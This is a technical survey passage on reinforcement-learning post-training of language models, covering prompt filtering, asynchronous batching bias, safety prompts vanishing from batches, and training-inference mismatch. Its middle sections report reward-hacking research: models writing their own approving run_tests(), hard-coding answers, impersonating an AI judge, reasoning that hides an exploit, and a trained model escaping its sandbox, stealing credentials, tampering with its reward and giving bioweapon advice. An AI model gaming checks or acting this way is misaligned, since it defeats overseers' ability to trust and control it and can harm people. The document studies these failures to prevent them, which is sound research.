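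If only a fifth of the prompts produce mixed groups, the method needs about five times as many rollouts to fill a batch. *DAPO* notes that the extra time can be smaller than that in a synchronous system, where a few long responses already determine how long generation takes. The extra time was still large in Zheng and colleagues' 1,000-step run with dynamic sampling, which spent 156 of its 178 hours on generation.

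Dynamic sampling changes the mixture of prompts in the batch, but this has less effect than it seems to. Let $d(x)$ be the original distribution of prompts, $w(x)$ the probability that prompt $x$ produces a mixed group, and $\bar g(x)$ the average update from one of its groups, counting degenerate groups as zero. After filtering, the prompt appears in proportion to $w(x)\,d(x)$. Each appearance now contributes $\bar g(x)/w(x)$ on average, because the zeros are gone, so the prompt's total contribution is proportional to

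$$w(x)\,d(x)\cdot\frac{\bar g(x)}{w(x)}=d(x)\,\bar g(x)$$

which is what it was before. The update becomes larger and less noisy, but its average direction stays the same.

This holds only if the update depends solely on advantages. GRPO's original formula also has a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference on every prompt in the batch, including those with degenerate groups. *DAPO* omits the penalty. If a team keeps it but discards degenerate groups, the penalty no longer applies to the prompts where the model's behaviour is most consistent.

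### Skipping prompts before generation

Zheng and colleagues' method, GRESO, tries to avoid generating degenerate groups at all. It relies on the fact that prompts tend to stay degenerate. More than 90% of the degenerate prompts in a given pass through the data had been degenerate in an earlier pass too. If a prompt's last $z$ groups were all degenerate, GRESO skips it with probability

$$1-p_e^{\,z}$$

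where $p_e$ is a base probability of trying the prompt again. With $p_e=0.5$ and three degenerate groups in a row, the system skips the prompt 87.5% of the time. GRESO keeps one value of $p_e$ for prompts that are too easy and another for those that are too hard. It adjusts both so that about a quarter of the groups it generates are degenerate, two thirds of them because they are too hard.

GRESO's largest reduction in rollouts was on a 7-billion-parameter model, which needed 3.4 million instead of the 11.4 million used with dynamic sampling, or 3.35 times fewer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was nearly equal, at 55.1% against 54.8%. Gholipour and colleagues report different scores for the method, but these are also close, at 61.5 against 61.3. The rollouts are counted only up to the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmarks, so the counts depend partly on when each run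 reached that checkpoint. Training times are a fairer comparison because they cover the same 1,000 steps. On a different set of problems, GRESO cut total training time from 178 hours to 88.

Researchers report similar savings with other predictors. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) reports performance comparable to dynamic sampling with 31–34% of the rollouts. According to Gholipour and colleagues, nobody has compared the predictors on the same workload.

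Unlike dynamic sampling, skipping prompts in advance changes the objective. A prompt with a 95% success rate still produces a mixed group about a third of the time, so skipping seven of every eight visits loses seven eighths of what the prompt would have contributed to training. Here $w(x)$ is the probability of visiting the prompt, and nothing cancels it, so training follows the changed mixture $w(x)\,d(x)$. Because $w(x)$ depends on how well the current policy does on the prompt, this mixture also changes during training. A team could restore the original mixture by weighting each visited group by $1/w(x)$, but a weight of 8 on a few groups would bring back much of the noise.

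### Prompts that never return

The risk is greatest when a team permanently removes a prompt. The prompt's success rate was high or zero under the policy at the time, but later updates can change that rate. If the model gets worse at a problem it used to solve, the system no longer samples that problem, so training can't correct the regression and the logs won't show it.

Zheng and colleagues found that about 20% of the prompts that had been degenerate became useful again. This is a good reason not to remove prompts permanently, but it doesn't measure how often models regress. In their examples, very easy prompts mostly stayed easy, while some hard ones became solvable. Chance also contributes, since a prompt with a steady 95% success rate will alternate between degenerate and mixed groups even if the model doesn't change.

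Gholipour and colleagues describe several remedies. GRESO and a similar method, HIVE, keep re-estimating how useful each prompt is. VCRL brings old prompts back through replay, and VIP gives unpromising prompts fewer rollouts instead of none. KGPS increases the uncertainty of its estimates as the policy changes, which seems the most natural remedy.

Replay doesn't always protect performance on easy prompts, though. Shen and colleagues' Prompt Replay mixes stored prompts with fresh ones and always samples new responses from the current policy, so reusing prompts causes no policy lag. But it stores prompts that give a strong training signal. A prompt the model always answers correctly would never enter the store, so Prompt Replay would not catch a regression on it.

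### Choosing responses by their reward

A team can also generate many responses to a prompt and train on only a few, which makes sense when memory limits the trainer more than the sampler. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) typically generated 64 responses, kept the 16 whose rewards varied most, and computed the advantages from only those 16. When rewards are 1 or 0 and there are enough of each, their method, PODS, keeps eight correct and eight wrong responses. This saves time only in the update, because all the responses must still be generated. On mathematics and chemistry problems, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, PODS reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast.

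With two reward levels, picking responses by outcome biases the update only by changing how much each prompt counts. If 8 of the 64 responses are correct, both the full group and the selected 16 push the policy, on average, from the typical wrong response toward the typical correct one, but the size of the push differs. Compared with a prompt that the model solves half the time, one that it solves an eighth of the time counts 0.44 times as much in the exact gradient of average reward, 0.66 times as much under GRPO on all 64 responses, and equally under PODS. PODS therefore gives prompts with very low or very high success rates more relative weight than the other two do.

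With more than two reward levels, the direction can change too. Xu and colleagues gave separate rewards for the correct answer, the format and the placement of tags. A rule that keeps the responses with the highest and lowest total rewards tends to drop those in the middle, such as a correct answer in the wrong format, so the model learns little from them.

In a comparison on grade-school mathematics, the rule that maximizes variance beat both random selection and selection of the highest rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute the highest-reward rule's weaker performance to the lack of negative feedback. Arithmetic supports this explanation, because if at least 16 of 64 responses are correct, the best 16 are all correct and the selected group is degenerate. As with Li and colleagues' early stopping, the comparison with random selection shows that the choice of responses matters. Xu and colleagues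 acknowledge that their method behaves off-policy and may be unsuitable when training must be strictly on-policy.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) defend such choices more broadly in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. Their derivation of a GRPO-style update, which omits clipping and division by the standard deviation, assumes nothing about where the responses came from. On this view, dropping some low-reward responses or giving high-reward ones more weight is a legitimate way to steer training. They also show that training can converge on an inferior policy when the sample is skewed and nothing limits the updates.

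A small example in the style of theirs shows how. An agent can give up, which earns 0, use a quick method that earns 0.8 on average, or use a careful method that earns 1. Suppose that these make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the training sample, whatever the policy does. The average reward is 0.58. Each option's push is its share of the sample multiplied by how far its reward is from the average:

| Option | Share of sample | Average reward | Push |
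|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 30% | 0 | −0.174 |
| Quick method | 60% | 0.8 | +0.132 |
| Careful method | 10% | 1 | +0.042 |

The quick method gains three times as fast as the careful one, and the policy eventually uses it almost every time. The effect is weaker in ordinary training because the sample follows the policy. The effect matters when something keeps removing one kind of response from the sample, and slow responses are the most obvious example.

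### Filling batches with whatever finishes first

In an asynchronous system, the trainer takes finished rollouts from a queue while the sampler continues to work. Short rollouts reach the queue first. Suppose a sampler runs 100 rollouts at a time and replaces each one as it finishes, and half of all rollouts take one minute while the other half take ten. About 100 short rollouts will finish before the first long one does, so the first batch of 100 would contain only short rollouts. If the trainer eventually uses every rollout, this bias fades, because in the long run short and long rollouts leave the system in the same proportions as they enter it.

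Two reports on recent models describe this problem at the start of training. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), short responses dominate the initial batches, and the model can overfit to them. The system can discard short responses that return early, and it limits how many rollouts from each dataset run at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model may learn a false connection between length and reward. Before the first update, its system generates enough rollouts for several batches, sorts them by length into as many bins as there are rollouts in a batch, and fills each batch with one from each bin. Neither report quantifies the bias or the effect of its remedy.

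A simpler precaution is to take rollouts in the order they started. The system in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains on the earliest-started rollouts among those that have finished. The trainer doesn't wait for a slow rollout, but the rollout goes to the front of the queue as soon as it ends.

Some evidence suggests that the bias can be small. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained a model on machine-learning engineering tasks, some of which fail immediately while others run for a long time. Asynchronous collection cut the average step from 97 minutes to 51. In two runs, the number of times each task entered training stayed within two steps of the median. The system queues whole groups, which also keeps slow and fast responses to the same task together. No task went missing, but the task counts don't cover the lengths or outcomes of the responses in the early batches.

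The bias lasts when a system throws slow responses away. Gao and colleagues start 1.25 times as many prompts as they need, with 1.25 times as many responses to each, and keep the first to finish. This made the longest response in a round up to 8.9 times shorter. Because always excluding slow prompts would distort the training data, they queue the prompts that miss out and run them in an occasional long round that waits for all their responses. The system still discards the slowest responses to the prompts it accepts in the other rounds. If it starts ten responses to a prompt and keeps eight, the model never learns from the slowest two.

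Those two are unlikely to be typical. In *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a web agent's failed runs took 12.5 steps on average at the start of training, and its successful runs took 5.1. Suppose five of ten responses succeed, and all five finish before any of the failures. The first eight then contain five successes and three failures, so the measured success rate is 63% instead of 50%, and the two longest failures are never penalized. Nohara and colleagues trained on only the shortest responses and found that responses grew longer, and they suspected the same cause.

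On hard tasks, the slowest runs may instead be the successful ones. *DORA* (2026), which describes another asynchronous system, treats the longest rollouts as indispensable because they carry so much of the learning signal. An agent that runs the full test suite or waits for a user's confirmation also tends to finish late. A system that drops late runs would reinforce such habits less often than their rewards justify, much as in the example of the quick and careful methods. Nobody seems to have measured this for safety-relevant habits. A team could check by logging the reward and length of both the responses it discards and those it keeps.

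### When a reliable behaviour drops out of the batch

Suppose a batch has room for 32 groups of eight rollouts. The team draws a quarter of its prompts from requests that the model should refuse or ask the user to clarify, and the rest from mathematics. The model solves the mathematics problems half the time and already handles the other prompts well. A response to one of these earns 1 if it refuses or asks, as appropriate, and 0 otherwise. With dynamic sampling, the share of the batch that these prompts fill depends on how reliable the model is:

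| Correct refusals and questions | Chance that a group is mixed | Share of the filtered batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 57% | 16% |

At 99%, the team believes a quarter of its training prompts are safety prompts, but only about one group in 40 is about safety. The other 39 all train the model to do better mathematics. Their updates change the same weights that produce refusals, and if they make refusals less likely, almost nothing in the batch counteracts that.

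Dynamic sampling doesn't cause this by itself, since degenerate groups would have had no effect anyway unless the loss included a KL penalty. It also keeps sampling the safety prompts. If the behaviour slips to 90%, they fill 16% of the batch again, and in a group with one failure out of eight, that failure gets an advantage of −2.65. If the prompts are removed permanently, the behaviour could fall to any level without a safety group entering the batch. GRESO's rule falls between dynamic sampling and permanent removal. If $p_e$ stayed at 0.5, it would sample a prompt with five degenerate groups in a row about once in 32 passes through the data, and a shorter run might never return to it.

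The claim that mathematics training would weaken refusals in this way is an inference from the arithmetic. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains the same model with and without prompt filtering and compares its refusals, but several experiments are relevant to parts of the argument.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO to recover from bad reasoning. On harmful prompts, the reward favoured harmful reasoning followed by a safe final answer. Answer safety levelled off early, and the reward for harmful reasoning then dominated the updates. The reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless requests, where the answers became less helpful. This supports the claim that when responses all score about the same on one part of a reward, the parts that still vary determine the updates. However, the answers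 to harmful prompts stayed safe, and the experiment did not filter prompts.

Training can make a model behave less safely when the reward favours something else. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents worked on tasks where breaking a restriction could raise the score. When an agent's permissions were restricted, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. After training on task reward alone, this fell to 25.0%. Training that also penalized violations raised it to 91.7%, and those agents did more useful work than the original model. Because violations could raise the reward, the pressure against safe behaviour was stronger than it would be if training only lacked safety prompts. An ordinary mathematics reward does not directly discourage refusals, so any loss of them would probably be slower.

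It could still happen, because updates on one kind of prompt often affect responses to another. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) collects several examples. In one, a model that learned to refuse harmful prompts also began refusing harmless ones. In another, a team rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts to make a model less inclined to agree with users, and the share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. These cases show that behaviour can shift on prompts that the reward didn't target, but they don't show whether mathematics training would make refusals more or less common.

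Some teams keep safety prompts in the mixture. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) trained on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts together, with separate rewards for safety and helpfulness. Its safety reward is a score between 0 and 1, so fewer groups are degenerate, with every response tied, than under a pass-or-fail check. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so tiny differences in score can count as much as large ones. If half the responses in a group score 0.98 and half 0.99, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. The model may then train on noise in the scoring.

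For a pass-or-fail reward, the simplest safeguard is to exempt a small set of safety prompts from skipping and removal, and to record the model's success rate on them, including in groups that the trainer discards. With eight such prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, a fall in the success rate from 99% to 90% would raise expected failures per batch from fewer than one to about six. A team that sees this can give those prompts more weight before the success rate falls further. The set also has to test more than plain refusals, because a model could keep refusing obviously harmful requests but stop asking for clarification on ambiguous ones.

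## How prompt order and sample count affect reward hacking

The order of training prompts and the number of rollouts per prompt can affect how soon a model starts reward hacking. In 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes, using more rollouts per prompt and putting easy prompts first could make hacking start earlier, while some other orderings nearly doubled the number of steps before it started. This is the most direct evidence that settings which affect training speed can also affect safety, though the models were small. A KL penalty, commonly used to keep a model close to its starting behaviour, can slow hacking but can also preserve the model's existing errors.

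### Training runs with planted loopholes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They used GRPO with 33 *recipes*, which differed in starting model, prompt order, learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt, mostly between 16 and 64. They ran the same recipe several times because chance affects which rollouts a model samples.

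A solution earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests. Each version of the task had one loophole. In the first version, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution, but did not show it. A model could write its own `run_tests()` that approved anything, and the system would accept the result. In the second version, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed the visible examples, so a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to those examples. Only 20 of the 325 runs used the second loophole, so the results below are mostly about models writing their own `run_tests()`.

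Deng, Bie and Ponomareva labelled every rollout as correct, hacking or other. Rigging the tests counted as hacking even when the solution itself was right. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack:

$$t_{50}=\min\{t: H_t\ge 0.5\}$$

Here $H_t$ is the share of rollouts that hack at step $t$. If a run never gets that far, its onset counts as the last step.

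How often a model hacked before training did not determine when it reached the onset of reward hacking. One model with a higher initial rate took longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Testing the starting model is therefore a poor way to predict when onset will occur. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times under different training recipes, and the timing varied even between repeated runs of one recipe.

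### Why larger groups can speed up hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that more rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking start earlier. They attribute this to the model having more chances to find a rare hack. If a model hacks in 1% of its attempts at a problem and no honest attempt succeeds, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

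That can't be the whole explanation, because a single hack is also a smaller share of a larger group. If the trainer only subtracts the group's mean reward, the two effects cancel almost exactly on average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare. In this example, the division makes the average push toward hacking about 1.8 times as strong with 64 rollouts as with 16. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so its average push toward hacking should depend less on group size, which would be easy to test.

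By the same arithmetic, a larger group is more likely to include a rare honest solution to a hard problem, which is a good reason to use large groups. Onset is also measured in steps, not rollouts. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised the responses per step from 256 to 1,024, so a run that reached onset in half as many steps would still have generated twice as many responses by then.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report similar evidence in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained open models at the UK AI Security Institute on programming tasks with three known exploits. Some of the models had learned about the exploits only from documents in earlier training. To get these models to hack, the researchers increased the group size and raised the upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens gain probability faster. They made both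 changes together, so their runs don't isolate the effect of group size.

### A simulator of training runs

To compare recipes without running each one, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator that contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probability that the model answers correctly, hacks or does something else. It draws imaginary rollouts from these probabilities and gives them advantages as GRPO would. It then adjusts the probabilities for every problem, including those that were not in the batch. For one behaviour on one problem, leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is

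$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t+b_t)$$

$\Delta_t$ is the change since the start of training in the log-odds of that behaviour against "something else", and $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. The sampled rollouts determine $A_t$ and $b_t$. A positive $A_t$ amplifies existing changes, while $b_t$ adds new ones, for example when a successful hack on one problem makes hacking more likely on another. If a model starts at 1% hacking and 99% "something else", hacking reaches 50% when $\Delta_t$ reaches about 4.6.

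The simulator learns from real runs how strongly success on each problem affects the others. In the main test, it learned from ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes without any training runs of that model. It also needed the larger model's starting probabilities, which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva estimated from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, in total about twenty times as many as a typical run of that model generates.

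The simulator's predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3% on average, or about 11 steps if the true onset is step 100. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean all eight recipes were in the right order. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe, checked against five others, had an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, so five runs are evidently too few to estimate precisely when hacking will start.

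For the recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because hacking never became dominant in those runs and every onset was counted as the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was also barely better than five real runs at predicting the step by which hacking would become dominant in the fastest fifth of runs. A cautious team would care more about that early onset than about the median.

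### Easy problems first

Many teams start with easy problems so that the model earns some reward from the beginning. In the *SimHack* experiments, reward hacking began earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack.

In GRPO, a hack gets a larger advantage when fewer honest solutions compete with it. Suppose one of 16 rollouts hacks. If seven others solve the problem honestly, the hack gets an advantage of +1. If all the others fail, it gets +3.87. A hack on a hard problem can therefore receive almost four times the reinforcement of a hack on a problem that the model solves about half the time. This would also be a reason not to put hard problems first, since that would group them at the start. The comparison of standard orderings did not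 include a hard-first ordering.

Those four orderings were random, easy-first, and sorted by how often the starting model hacked each problem, either from most to least or from least to most. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva also designed orderings by hand to delay hacking, picked four that did well in the simulator, and trained real models on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with the four standard orderings. *Clean accuracy*, the share of responses that solved the problem without hacking, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 52%, for example.

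The delay is large, but the simulator may not account for all of it. People had already designed these orderings to delay hacking, and the comparison includes no similar designs that the simulator rejected. The gain in clean accuracy may also come partly from longer training, since it was measured over the period before hacking began, which was nearly twice as long. The result is still just as useful to a team that only wants more training steps from the same problems before hacking begins.

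The simulator can also rank problems by how much a successful hack on each one spreads to the others. For the second loophole, flawed solutions that happened to pass the examples were common at first and openly hard-coded answers were rare, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. Counting the most frequent failures before training would have missed this. One of the problems the simulator ranked near the top had a response that listed the example inputs with their answers and returned zero for everything else.

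These experiments varied prompt order and group size to study reward hacking, not to make training faster. But training systems can produce an easy-first order as a side effect, for example when short answers fill the first asynchronous batches or when *SortedRL* sorts responses by length. Such sorting usually covers a few batches, while the easy-first recipe sorted the whole set of problems, so any effect on hacking would probably be weaker.

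### Why some hacks spread and others fade

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one problem affects its behaviour on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had 101,706 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications, such as 6 × 7, giving each answer as two digits. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

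One experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the figure after training averaged 16.0% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as high, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs and made up more than 70% of accepted answers on average.

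The reason is that a wrong answer earns a positive advantage where the checker accepts it and a negative one where the checker rejects it. Both affect the same weights. Under simplifying assumptions, the combined push on a wrong answer $h$ is proportional to

$$u_{\text{eff}}(h)-\bar V$$

where $\bar V$ is the share of all the model's answers that the checker accepts. The term $u_{\text{eff}}(h)$ measures how much of the model's tendency to write $h$ falls on problems that accept it, giving more weight to problems whose updates carry over strongly.

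Suppose the model is equally likely to write the wrong answer "37" on all 64 problems, and it passes on 48 of them. When half of the model's answers pass, each problem where "37" passes pushes it up by 0.5, and each problem where it fails pushes it down by 0.5. The total is 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16. Once 90% of the model's answers pass, the total becomes 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6. A wrong answer can therefore become more common early in training and less common later. A wrong answer that passes on every problem is never pushed down in this way.

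To check that shared weights were responsible, Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the model. The effect of sharing a wrong answer then disappeared. Their formula predicts the effects only roughly, because it describes just one of the ways problems affect each other. It correctly predicted the direction of the combined effect for 93% of the averages they checked, but for only 70% of individual problems.

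The first loophole in *SimHack* works on every problem, so it is at the dangerous end of this range. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest a similar explanation for why, in earlier studies, a hack that edited the test file spread but errors specific to single tasks did not. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it on language models.

Their results also suggest fixing checker errors shared across problems before errors specific to one problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The first stopped the checker from accepting one wrong answer that all 64 problems shared, and the second stopped it from accepting 64 different wrong answers, one per problem. Accuracy ended at 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and with the higher learning rate the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 either way, so the training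 curve would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

### Fewer prompts, faster hacking

Hacking can also start sooner when a team trains on a smaller set of prompts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model judged each solution, and the reward was the share of eight votes in the solution's favour. The researchers had not planted a loophole, but the model learned to exploit the judge, so reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the model's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant.

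They then repeated the run with a random 20% of the training problems and kept the other settings the same. Training reward rose faster. On new problems, reward rose more slowly after an initial period, and accuracy was lower. Training on fewer problems therefore sped up hacking mainly on those problems, and part of the change was ordinary overfitting.

The same reduction did much more damage when a program checked the answers against the correct ones, and the reward on new problems fell far behind. Kenton and colleagues conclude that fooling a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill, probably because one trick works on many questions. They warn that even a few hackable prompts could therefore have an outsized effect.

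This experiment matters for prompt selection because permanently removing prompts also shrinks the training set. However, Kenton and colleagues kept a random fifth of their problems, while most filters remove problems that the model always or never solves. A filter could also remove prompts on which the model already hacks every time, since all of its answers to those prompts get the same reward.

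### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

In theory, training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ ends at a policy $\pi_\beta$ that multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. Two responses to the same prompt with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10% of the time. If accepted answers get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and $\beta=0.3$, these rise to about 77% and 19%. A weaker penalty moves them toward 80% and 20%, but the correct answer remains four times as likely as the hack.

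Preserving that ratio helps if training would otherwise amplify the hack, but hurts if training would have reduced it. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own wrong answer, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 stopped hacking from declining and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A $\beta$ of 0.3 is a far stronger penalty than the 0.001 used in most of the *SimHack* runs, where hacking still became dominant under many recipes.

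Intermediate penalties slowed hacking in larger models but did not reliably prevent it. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using a prompt that described the exploits and told the model not to use them. With the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four learned to hack in most settings, and they learned faster when the penalty was lower.

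The penalty may also have made hacking harder to notice. In two runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in $\beta$, hacking rates were similar, but the model with the penalty was much more likely to write reasoning that did not match what it did. It would reason as if to solve the problem, then submit the exploit. Golechha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they ran too few seeds to claim that the penalty is the cause. If it is, a team that relies on reading a model's reasoning could catch fewer hacks after adding a KL penalty.

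A different constraint limits the direction of updates. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions of weight updates shift much more in runs with hacking than in clean ones. Their method restricts each gradient to directions taken from a clean reference. In their mathematics experiments, this delayed hacking and better preserved task performance. The method requires a trustworthy reference, which may be hard to get when nobody knows all the loopholes.

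### Why an early onset matters

When a model starts reward hacking earlier, training mostly reinforces cheating for more of the run. The model then learns less about the task. More worryingly, it could also learn to cheat or cause harm elsewhere. According to Golechha and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack in the company's own programming environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

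In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at a much larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made unauthorized attacks in these tests. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons.

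The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for behaving badly. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. This makes the problem harder to detect, and they report that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of it. A team that doesn't notice the problem when it starts during training may therefore not notice the damage afterwards.

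In open models, reward hacking has spread less consistently to other behaviour. Golechha and colleagues found hacking in most runs but only patchy misalignment. One 7-billion-parameter model behaved badly in 65% of cases on a test about framing a colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on each of the other three tests. The control for this model, trained with the exploits disabled, also became slightly more misaligned, so hacking may not explain all of the change. They suspect that models learn something narrower from three easily memorized exploits than they would from many varied ones.

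*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) reports no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on a subset of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests. Successful hacking stayed very rare in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence about models that hack most of the time.

None of these experiments varied when hacking began. A model that hacks for 150 steps will probably generalize more from it than one that hacks for 50, but the effect could also level off soon after hacking starts. To test this, a team could use the *SimHack* recipes to train the same model with an early-onset and a late-onset ordering, stop both runs at the same step, and compare how the two models behave on tasks outside programming.

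## Using different software to generate and to train

The sampler and the trainer are usually separate programs, because each is much faster at its own job. Even with identical weights, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The difference is tiny for most tokens, but it shifts each update in a way that doesn't depend on which answers were right. In several experiments, training collapsed in runs with this difference, while matched runs without it kept improving. Remedies range from a correction that makes training about 1% slower to software that makes generation about 60% slower.

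### Why the same weights give different probabilities

A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that has no number between 2 and 3. There, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because 2.5 rounds down. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token, and the sampler and the trainer perform them in different orders.

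The order depends on the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor. Inference kernels suit small batches and often compute a sum in one go, while training kernels split the work into many parallel pieces, according to *Bitwise-exact Batch Invariant On-Policy Reinforcement Learning with vLLM and TorchTitan* (2025), by the developers of vLLM, a widely used inference engine. Zhang, Ding and colleagues add that the order also changes with the number of processors that share a layer, and that different models of processor can give different results.

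Even a single engine can give different results for the same input, because many kernels change the order of addition when the batch size changes. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a 235-billion-parameter model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

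Lower precision makes rounding coarser. Most training uses a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, it is about 1.00098 (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). BF16 is coarser because it uses more of its bits to represent much larger and much smaller numbers. Many samplers use 8 bits to save time while the trainer uses 16.

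Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences. When two experts have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one processes a token, and this can change the output a lot. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, passed about 20 million tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, through both a sampler and a trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the ordinary model.

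Rounding isn't the only cause of differences between the sampler and the trainer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists two others. The sampler may report probabilities that don't include its temperature and token cut-off, and the trainer may split the text into different tokens, as in the earlier example of "having". Recording token numbers instead of text completely prevents the second problem, so that problem is worth fixing before the harder ones.

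The mismatch is uneven across tokens. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model began a solution with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs agreed closely on most of these tokens, but where the model wrote "that", the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break, with a probability of about 56%. Such a disagreement would barely show in an average over the whole text.

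### How failed runs led to the two engines

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported the problem in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They compared the token probabilities from vLLM with those from FSDP, a common training program, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

Yao, Liu and colleagues first suspected vLLM. They changed it to report the probabilities it had actually sampled from and to compute the model's last layer at 32-bit precision. According to a later talk on the work, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026), both changes helped, but a gap remained between the two programs' probabilities. The largest gap within a response was bigger for longer responses, and when the programs differed more in how they divided the model among processors.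 The team therefore left the gap in place and corrected the update for it, which improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model. The correction made little difference on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller gap.

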